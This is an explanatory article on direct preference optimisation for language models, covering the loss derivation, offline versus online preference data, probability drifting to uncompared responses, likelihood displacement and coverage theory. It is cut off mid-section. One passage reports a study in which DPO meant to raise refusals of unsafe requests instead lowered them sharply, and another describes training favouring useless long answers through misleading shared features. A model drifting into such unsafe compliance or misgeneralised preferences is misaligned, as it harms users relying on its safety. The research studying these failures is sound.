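# Direct preference optimisation without online exploration: out-of-distribution failures, noisy data and iterative regeneration

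## How DPO learns from preference pairs, and what offline and online mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which somebody has judged better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was until then the standard way to fit language models to people's preferences.

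Much of DPO's simplicity comes from training on a fixed set of preference pairs. The model changes as it trains, but nobody samples responses from the updated model, so errors introduced by training can go uncorrected. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that generating new responses during training had been quite important in some experiments, while fixed data had been sufficient in others. Wrong labels may make this weakness worse, and generating and judging new responses in rounds may partly fix it.

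### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is called a policy. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, training a pretrained model to reproduce good example responses. These examples don't show which of two passable answers is better, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

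To create a preference pair, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The annotator may be a person, an AI judge, a separate scoring model or an automatic checker. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$.

To get from picks to something a computer can maximise, both RLHF and DPO normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

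$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three units higher, 95%. Under the model, annotators therefore sometimes pick the worse response. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. This property makes DPO possible. The model also makes preferences transitive. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that DPO inherits this transitivity and therefore cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

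In classic RLHF, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a separate network that scores responses, by adjusting its weights $\phi$ until the observed picks become as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. They then look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

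The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, writes to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model with which training started. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when $\pi_\theta$ favours responses that are improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This direction is called reverse KL because the samples come from the policy being trained. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring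 answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

The usual algorithm for this maximisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from each score. The update then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. PPO may use a response for several updates, but it limits the response's influence once the policy's probability of producing it has changed a lot. The updated policy then writes the next batch. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. PPO must also generate text throughout training.

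### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Take a single prompt and any reward $r$. Maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Now move the reward inside the logarithm and define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a sum over every possible response. The expression becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore that new distribution:

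$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength of the reweighting depends on $\beta$. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one unit. Under the optimal policy, the better response is only 1.2 times as probable as the other at $\beta = 5$, but 2.7 times at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move the policy from its reference, but a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

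As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to get $Z(x)$. The trick in DPO is to turn it round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Read this way, any policy that training might produce comes with a reward for which it would be optimal. The first term is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable than they were under the reference, and negative for those it has made less probable. The second term is still beyond computing, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains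 is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains nothing except the two policies. Choosing $\theta$ so as to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The margin $m_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the average is over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. When training begins, the policy and reference are usually the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat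 r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is close to $\beta$ when the implicit reward of the rejected response is much higher than that of the chosen one, and close to zero when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The RLHF objective averages over $y \sim \pi_\theta$, responses that the policy generates, whereas the DPO loss averages over $\mathcal{D}$, a dataset of existing pairs. Computing the DPO loss therefore doesn't require sampling new responses. Each training step computes the probabilities of two given responses under the policy and the reference model, then updates the policy, which is about as simple as supervised fine-tuning.

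In an early test by Rafailov and colleagues on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, later tuned PPO more carefully and found that it beat DPO in all their dialogue and coding experiments, so the earlier result is better evidence of DPO's convenience than of its superiority. The two methods share an objective, but Tajwar and colleagues point out that they would reach the same optimal policy only with full data coverage and infinite computation.

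### Timing, authorship and exploration

Researchers describe ordinary DPO as offline, off-policy or both. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms, but they mean different things.

Training is offline if it uses only pairs collected beforehand, and online if a person or program generates and judges new responses while it runs. It is on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained, in its current or a very recent state, and off-policy if they come from somewhere else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Older usage in reinforcement learning is less consistent. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), "off-policy", "batch" and "offline" can all describe learning from previously collected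 data, but off-policy methods often gather more data as they go, and "batch" sometimes means collecting data in repeated rounds.

Whether training is online or offline doesn't determine whether its data are on-policy. A developer can sample responses from a model just before training it and then freeze the set, which makes the training offline but the data on-policy at the first update. Another developer can keep adding freshly judged responses from a stronger model during training, which makes the training online but the data off-policy.

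Data can also be more or less on-policy, because after one update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the data. Zhao and colleagues use the term only for responses from the current policy, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the same model. The looser definition seems more practical, since PPO itself reuses its samples across updates.

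PPO generates new responses during training, but the reward model that scores them learned from a fixed set of human comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues therefore class PPO as a form of offline reinforcement learning, even though it generates its responses online. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline runs that shared one loss function and differed only in the source of the responses. The model that judged the online responses had learned from the same pairs that the offline runs used directly, so any advantage of the online runs must come from which responses were judged rather than from extra human information.

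A further distinction is between passive and deliberate exploration. In passive exploration, as Xie, Foster and colleagues define it in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), responses come straight from the current policy, with no mechanism to encourage diversity. A response with a probability of one in a million will then turn up about once in a million draws, even if the model is up to date. Deliberate exploration adds a term to the loss, or a sampling rule, that favours responses about which little is known. Xie and colleagues do this with a one-line change to the DPO objective. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) draws the line differently, between passive and "active" exploration. It counts as active a scheme in which the model writes several candidates and a reward model's scores determine how likely each is to enter the comparison. That scheme learns from past feedback,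 but it favours responses that already score well, which may not be the ones about which little is known.

### Four ways of getting the pairs

The Zephyr recipe, which did much to popularise DPO, followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of responses written by other models. This training is offline, the data is off-policy, and the model being trained does no exploration. DPO permits this because its loss accepts preference pairs from any source. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count that as an advantage over PPO and its relative GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which depend on samples from the current policy or one only slightly older.

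Rafailov and colleagues outlined DPO as a method that samples pairs of responses once from the starting model, has people label them, and then trains on them. Their own experiments departed from this, using summaries from a different but similarly trained model and dialogue responses from an unknown one. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on AI agents for long research tasks, follows the outline more closely and gives the high cost of online training as its reason for choosing DPO. The fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and each of the two best-scoring attempts is paired with each of the two worst. A filter keeps only pairs whose chosen attempt scored strictly higher, which leaves up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. This is offline training on data that start out on-policy and become less so with every update.

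In iterative DPO, the latest model generates a new batch of responses each round, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains on the result. Kim and colleagues describe such methods as, strictly speaking, only partially online, because data arrive in batches between model updates. Within a round, the pairs become outdated as the model changes, just as they do when DPO trains on a single early batch.

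Regeneration can also happen at every step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which each training iteration samples two responses from the current model, an AI judge picks one, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair. This method is fully online and on-policy, though its exploration is still passive.

| Source of the pairs | New responses judged during training? | Who wrote the responses? | Exploration |
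|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | No (offline) | Other models (off-policy) | None by the model in training |
| One batch from the starting model | No (offline) | The starting model (on-policy at first, then less and less) | Passive, before training only |
| New batch each round | Yes, between rounds (online in batches) | The latest model (on-policy when each round begins) | Passive |
| New pairs at every step | Yes (online) | The current model (on-policy) | Passive |

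Lanchantin and colleagues cover most of the settings in this table by varying $s$, the number of updates between the points at which the response generator receives the newest weights. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, and they also ran 5, 10 and 100. No value of $s$ covers the public dataset, because even at $s = \infty$ the starting model writes the responses. Two papers that both report on "offline DPO" may therefore have tested rather different things.

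### Three failures under one name

"Out-of-distribution" describes something unlike the training data, and the literature on DPO applies the term to at least three problems.

One out-of-distribution case is an unfamiliar prompt. Rafailov and colleagues tested models trained on Reddit posts by having them summarise newspaper articles. When the models always picked the most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. With slightly random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. They called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. Xiao and colleagues conclude the opposite in their survey, arguing that DPO overfits its pairs while a separate reward model learns preferences that carry over to new data. A single transfer between two summarising tasks is weak evidence against this, though it does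 show that the weakness is not universal. Regenerating responses to the old prompts would not add any new prompts.

A different mismatch exists before training starts if the dataset consists of responses that the model would rarely write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares the probabilities that each starting model assigns to two responses from the dataset and two of its own, using 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Every model assigned higher probability to its own responses. Sampling nearly guarantees this result, so it confirms the mismatch but doesn't measure how much it harms training. When the dataset comes from another source, Rafailov and colleagues partly address the mismatch by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference policy.

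The remaining failure occurs when the trained policy answers a prompt from the data with a response that is unlike either one in the pair and that no annotator has compared with another. Xu and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in this sense when they warn that DPO can favour responses absent from its data. Sampling the pairs from the starting model removes the initial mismatch, but the policy can still drift towards such responses during training while the pairs stay fixed.

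## What the DPO loss leaves undecided about responses outside the data

A policy can drift towards responses that no annotator has compared because the DPO loss contains no term for them. Collecting the terms of the margin for one pair gives

$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

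The reference terms are constants, so the loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. If both probabilities halve, the ratio and the loss stay the same. The freed probability must go to other responses, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that each pair gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. Both can rise above their reference values or fall below them, even towards zero, without increasing the loss.

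The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO does not prevent the policy from putting high probability on responses outside the data, because every policy is the optimum for some reward function. A policy that puts 90% of its probability on an unseen response is optimal for a reward function that gives this response a very high value, and no pair in the dataset rules out that value.

### Three responses and one comparison

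Xu and colleagues give a minimal example. A prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the DPO loss, although 90% of its responses are ones the reference never gives. PPO would arrive at (1, 0, 0), because any probability on $y_3$ makes the KL penalty infinite.

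Xu and colleagues use the example to complete a proof that the policies PPO can reach from a given dataset form a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. For any best-fitting reward model, the optimal policy has an implicit reward equal to the model's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Its DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, and no policy can do better. So every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, but PPO cannot reach the DPO solution (0.1, 0, 0.9). DPO can therefore still exploit reward errors, because any policy PPO can find that exploits a flaw in the reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

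The subset is proper only because the reference gives a response zero probability, though. If the reference gives every response some probability and the reward model can take any value, then every DPO solution is also the optimal policy for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so the two sets coincide. PPO's advantage must then come from the reward models that training finds in practice. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. Their theorems on data coverage build on this difference.

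A theorem about sets of solutions doesn't show which one training will find. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the best response to each prompt was known and the data compared only a few of the others. DPO gave some uncompared responses more probability than the reference had, in one highlighted case 0.23 instead of 0.11. The reward model also overrated responses outside the data, but PPO's KL penalty reduced the effect. Training can therefore end in a solution that raises the probability of responses outside the data, though the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a language model.

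### The same problem without a zero

The problem remains when the reference probabilities are all positive, such as 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. This case matters because language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are never exactly zero. The table compares two possible policies at $\beta = 0.1$, again with a single pair in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | Reverse KL | Implied chance that $y_1$ beats $y_3$ |
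|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| Policy A | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0102 | 0.489 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 | 3.26 | 37% |

Under both policies, $y_1$ is 100 times as probable as $y_2$, so both have a margin of $0.1 \times \log 100 \approx 0.46$ and a loss of $-\log \sigma(0.46) \approx 0.489$. Policy A mostly gives the response that won the comparison, while Policy B mostly gives one that nobody judged. Policy B's reverse KL is about five times as large as Policy A's.

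The RLHF objective does distinguish A from B, because it subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence. The penalty is 0.06 for A and 0.33 for B, so A scores higher if $y_1$ and $y_3$ are equally good. But the difference is small, and a reward model that overrated $y_3$ by about 0.3 would reverse the order. With a small $\beta$, the KL penalty therefore gives PPO only modest protection against the reward model's errors.

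Policies A and B also give different predictions for how $y_1$ would fare against $y_3$, as the last column shows. Around a hundred comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ would usually distinguish the two policies, but the dataset has none. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum if every response has some chance of entering the pairs and the reference gives every response positive probability. The ambiguity therefore comes from missing comparisons rather than from the logistic form of the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to an oversimplified regulariser, the part of the loss that should restrain the policy. Restoring the regulariser's complete form determines the ratio of policy to reference probability for every unobserved response. That form sums over all possible responses, which are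 too many to compute, so the paper approximates it. The two explanations are compatible, because both remedies include the missing responses.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Many public datasets have only one label for each pair, so the recorded preference for the chosen response is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the policies minimising the loss are then independent of the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, developers stop training early and use other restraints, such as weight decay, which preserve some of the reference's influence.

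### Why both probabilities can fall

Nothing so far explains why training would end at policy B rather than policy A, and in the simplest setting it wouldn't. In that setting, each response has its own score, which training can adjust without affecting the others, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A plain gradient step on the pair raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. If training starts from the reference in the table and stops when $y_1$ is 100 times as probable as $y_2$, the probability of the chosen response, $y_1$, never falls. The final probabilities are about (0.986, 0.010, 0.004), which gives $y_3$ even less than policy A does.

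In language models it often does. Several groups have found that the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable during DPO, with the rejected one falling faster. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, criticise the subset theorem for covering only the end of training, and look for an explanation in the gradient. They calculate how steeply the loss changes with each of the two probabilities:

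$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

Once the rejected response is 100 times less probable than the chosen one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the chosen one's. According to Yan and colleagues, DPO then degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. Chosen responses share many tokens and patterns with rejected ones, so their probability falls too, and the lost probability spreads to responses outside the data.

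Shared weights matter more here than the steepness of the loss. The loss's slopes with respect to the two responses' log probabilities are always equal and opposite, and if each response had its own score, as above, the chosen response would still become more likely. In a neural network, the same weights produce both responses, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

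Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small network with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were chosen and four were rejected, each starting at a probability of 0.12, and the other two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more probable at first but later declined, while the rejected ones fell towards zero and the unseen ones gained. Yan and colleagues report milder effects when the pairs come from the model being trained. Rejected responses then start with a higher probability, so they take longer to reach the range where the gradient becomes extreme.

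DPO need not spread probability evenly over unseen responses. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which analyses how individual training steps change a model's predictions, also covers this effect.

Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes down the last of them. The softmax gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. After one fairly large step, the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The penalised token has lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token has gained eight, nearly all from the two tokens that the step did not target. If the step had pushed down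 the token at 0.30 instead, the one at 0.09 would have fallen only to about 0.07. Penalising text that the model would hardly ever write therefore takes more probability from the other alternatives than penalising likelier text does, which is another reason to expect trouble from pairs written by other models.

In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this side effect as long as the two responses share the same preceding text. After they diverge, each has its own context and the cancellation is no longer exact. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result, that a single DPO update can move probability to outputs that are not preferred, especially ones that were already probable. In such cases the policy produces more of what it was already likely to produce, rather than unusual text. Those outputs may be bad, and the preference pairs did not test them.

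*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, finds that it declines steadily under DPO, and concludes that probability is moving outside the data. It attributes this to both the form of the loss and the offline setting. However, any particular long response has a tiny probability, so even if the probabilities of both responses fell to zero, almost no probability would be freed for others. The conclusion therefore holds only if similar responses also become less probable. The paper considers this likely, and it is plausible because all responses depend on the same model weights, but the combined probability of two responses doesn't establish it.

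Another explanation, which *MaPPO* attributes to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, is that the fall is an expected result of training. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If the chosen responses resemble what the reference would write, as they should after supervised fine-tuning on them, their average log probability must fall as soon as the policy changes. Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to assume the reference resembles all the responses in the pairs, both chosen and rejected. Then only the average over both kinds has to fall, and the log probability of the chosen responses could still rise.

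### Similar pairs and opposite answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of the chosen response "likelihood displacement". They distinguish benign cases, where the probability goes to equally good responses, from catastrophic ones, where it goes to much worse ones. To keep the experiment as simple as possible, they trained three language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed with the statement. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO.

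The probability of the chosen answer fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Earlier papers had attributed the drop to limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of examples, but none of these can be essential if one prompt and one-word answers are enough to cause it. Razin and colleagues also found the drop in models trained without supervised fine-tuning.

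Their explanation concerns the last step of a language model's computation. The model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, and each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$ of its own. The score of a token is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the score of every token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem, though real token vectors have thousands. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, 2) and "Yes" (−1, −2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), so a step of size one in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three began with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they now have about 0.45, 0.02 and 0.53. "No" has become more probable relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the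 most probable answer is now "Yes". The two negative answers are so alike that the difference between them has little to do with being negative. Razin and colleagues' full analysis also lets the token vectors change during training.

For longer responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures how similar the chosen and rejected responses are. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the vectors $h$ over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses, the score is $\langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response, known as displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the ranking of the groups by score exactly matched their ranking by displacement. Training on groups with low scores even made the chosen responses more probable. The edit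 distance between the two responses did not predict displacement, so responses with different wording can still have similar representations in the model.

Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. After DPO, the share of training requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. They report similar drops on held-out requests.

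The models had written both responses in each pair, so other models' text cannot have caused the failure. Sampling from the starting model avoids very improbable rejected responses, but it can produce pairs that are too similar. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but the gains were smaller. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

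### When an unseen response is the right one

An unseen response may also be better than anything in the data, in which case the policy ought to move towards it. Song and colleagues construct an example with three responses described by two features each: (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. Both the true reward and the policy's scores are weighted sums of these features, and the reference gives each response a probability of one third. With reward weights of 1 and 10, the responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response and defeat the purpose of the example.)

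The pairs compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. Annotators prefer $y_2$ about 99% of the time, so DPO learns a reward for $y_2$ that is 4.5 higher than for $y_1$. In feature space, $y_3$ lies as far beyond $y_2$ as $y_2$ lies beyond $y_1$, so the same weights give $y_3$ a reward another 4.5 higher. At $\beta = 1$, the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 0.99, $y_2$ about 0.01 and $y_1$ almost nothing. This shift improves the policy, even though it makes both responses in the data less probable, including the one that annotators preferred.

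Song and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They drew 10,000 pairs from 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the average log probability of preferred responses and raised that of the excluded best response. They then used 500 responses that shared no features, assigned rewards at random and drew pairs from only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although training had no information about whether those responses were good or bad.

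The loss alone does not explain this last result. With a separate score for each response and a uniform start, plain gradient descent would make the unseen half less probable, because raising one score and lowering another by the same amount can only increase the total weight of the responses in the pairs. The optimiser or the form of the policy probably played a part. The contrast between the two tests still makes sense, because when responses share no features, comparisons among some of them carry no information about the rest.

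A model therefore extrapolates well only if responses with similar learned features deserve similar rewards, and the training pairs vary along the features that determine quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that the DPO objective has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the pairs. If such a response becomes more likely, it does so through features it shares with responses in the pairs.

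Shared features can just as easily mislead. Suppose the features in the three-response example represent length, with $y_1$ short, $y_2$ medium and $y_3$ very long, and people like medium answers but find very long ones useless. Annotators would still prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ about 99% of the time, and DPO would still give $y_3$ a probability of 0.99. The pairs and the loss are the same as when $y_3$ was the best response, so only a comparison that includes $y_3$ could reveal the mistake.

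## The coverage that offline training needs

The comparisons that the data must include depend on which responses the trained policy might learn to give. Coverage describes how well the data match a policy's responses, and theorists measure it with the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If a policy gives some response 20 times as often as the reference does, that response appears only a twentieth as often in pairs sampled from the reference as in pairs sampled from the policy. Song and colleagues use this ratio to prove that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. In their analysis, both responses in every pair come from the reference policy.

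### Global and local coverage

Under global coverage, a single constant limits the ratio for every prompt, response and policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}} \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

Some policies always give the same response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any response.

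Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, a region that theorists call a KL ball. For every radius $\varepsilon$ there must be a constant $C_\varepsilon$ such that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_\varepsilon$$

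The table gives both constants for a single prompt with three possible responses and a radius of 0.5.

| Reference probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Global constant | Local constant at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | infinite | 1.9 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.4999995, 0.4999995, 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 51,000 |

If the reference never gives $y_3$, any policy that does has an infinite ratio, so global coverage fails. Local coverage still holds, because such a policy also has an infinite KL divergence and so lies outside every KL ball. Raising the reference probability of $y_3$ from zero to one in a million hardly changes the reference, but the local constant jumps to 51,000. The KL divergence is an average, so a policy can give $y_3$ about 5% of the time, or 51,000 times as often as the reference, and still stay within 0.5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that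 the ratio can grow as fast as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y \mid x))$. Local coverage always holds for some finite constant, so their assumption is really that the constant is reasonably small.

Global coverage is unachievable in practice for a language model if every response counts separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and at least one of them must have a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. Coverage can also be measured using features of the responses. In the earlier example where $y_3$ lay beyond $y_2$ in feature space, the feature-based measure that Song and colleagues use is 2 for each response in the data and 10 for the missing $y_3$, if $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often. The data then cover $y_3$ without containing it, provided that the features determine the reward.

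### Accurate rewards and a bad policy

The counterexample by Xu and colleagues, in which the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimised the DPO loss, relied on an annotator who always picked the same response. Under Bradley-Terry that implies an infinite gap in reward. It also let the implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. Song and colleagues remove both features. They limit the true reward to the range from $-R$ to $R$ and suppose that DPO has learned it well on the reference's own responses:

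$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big] \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$$

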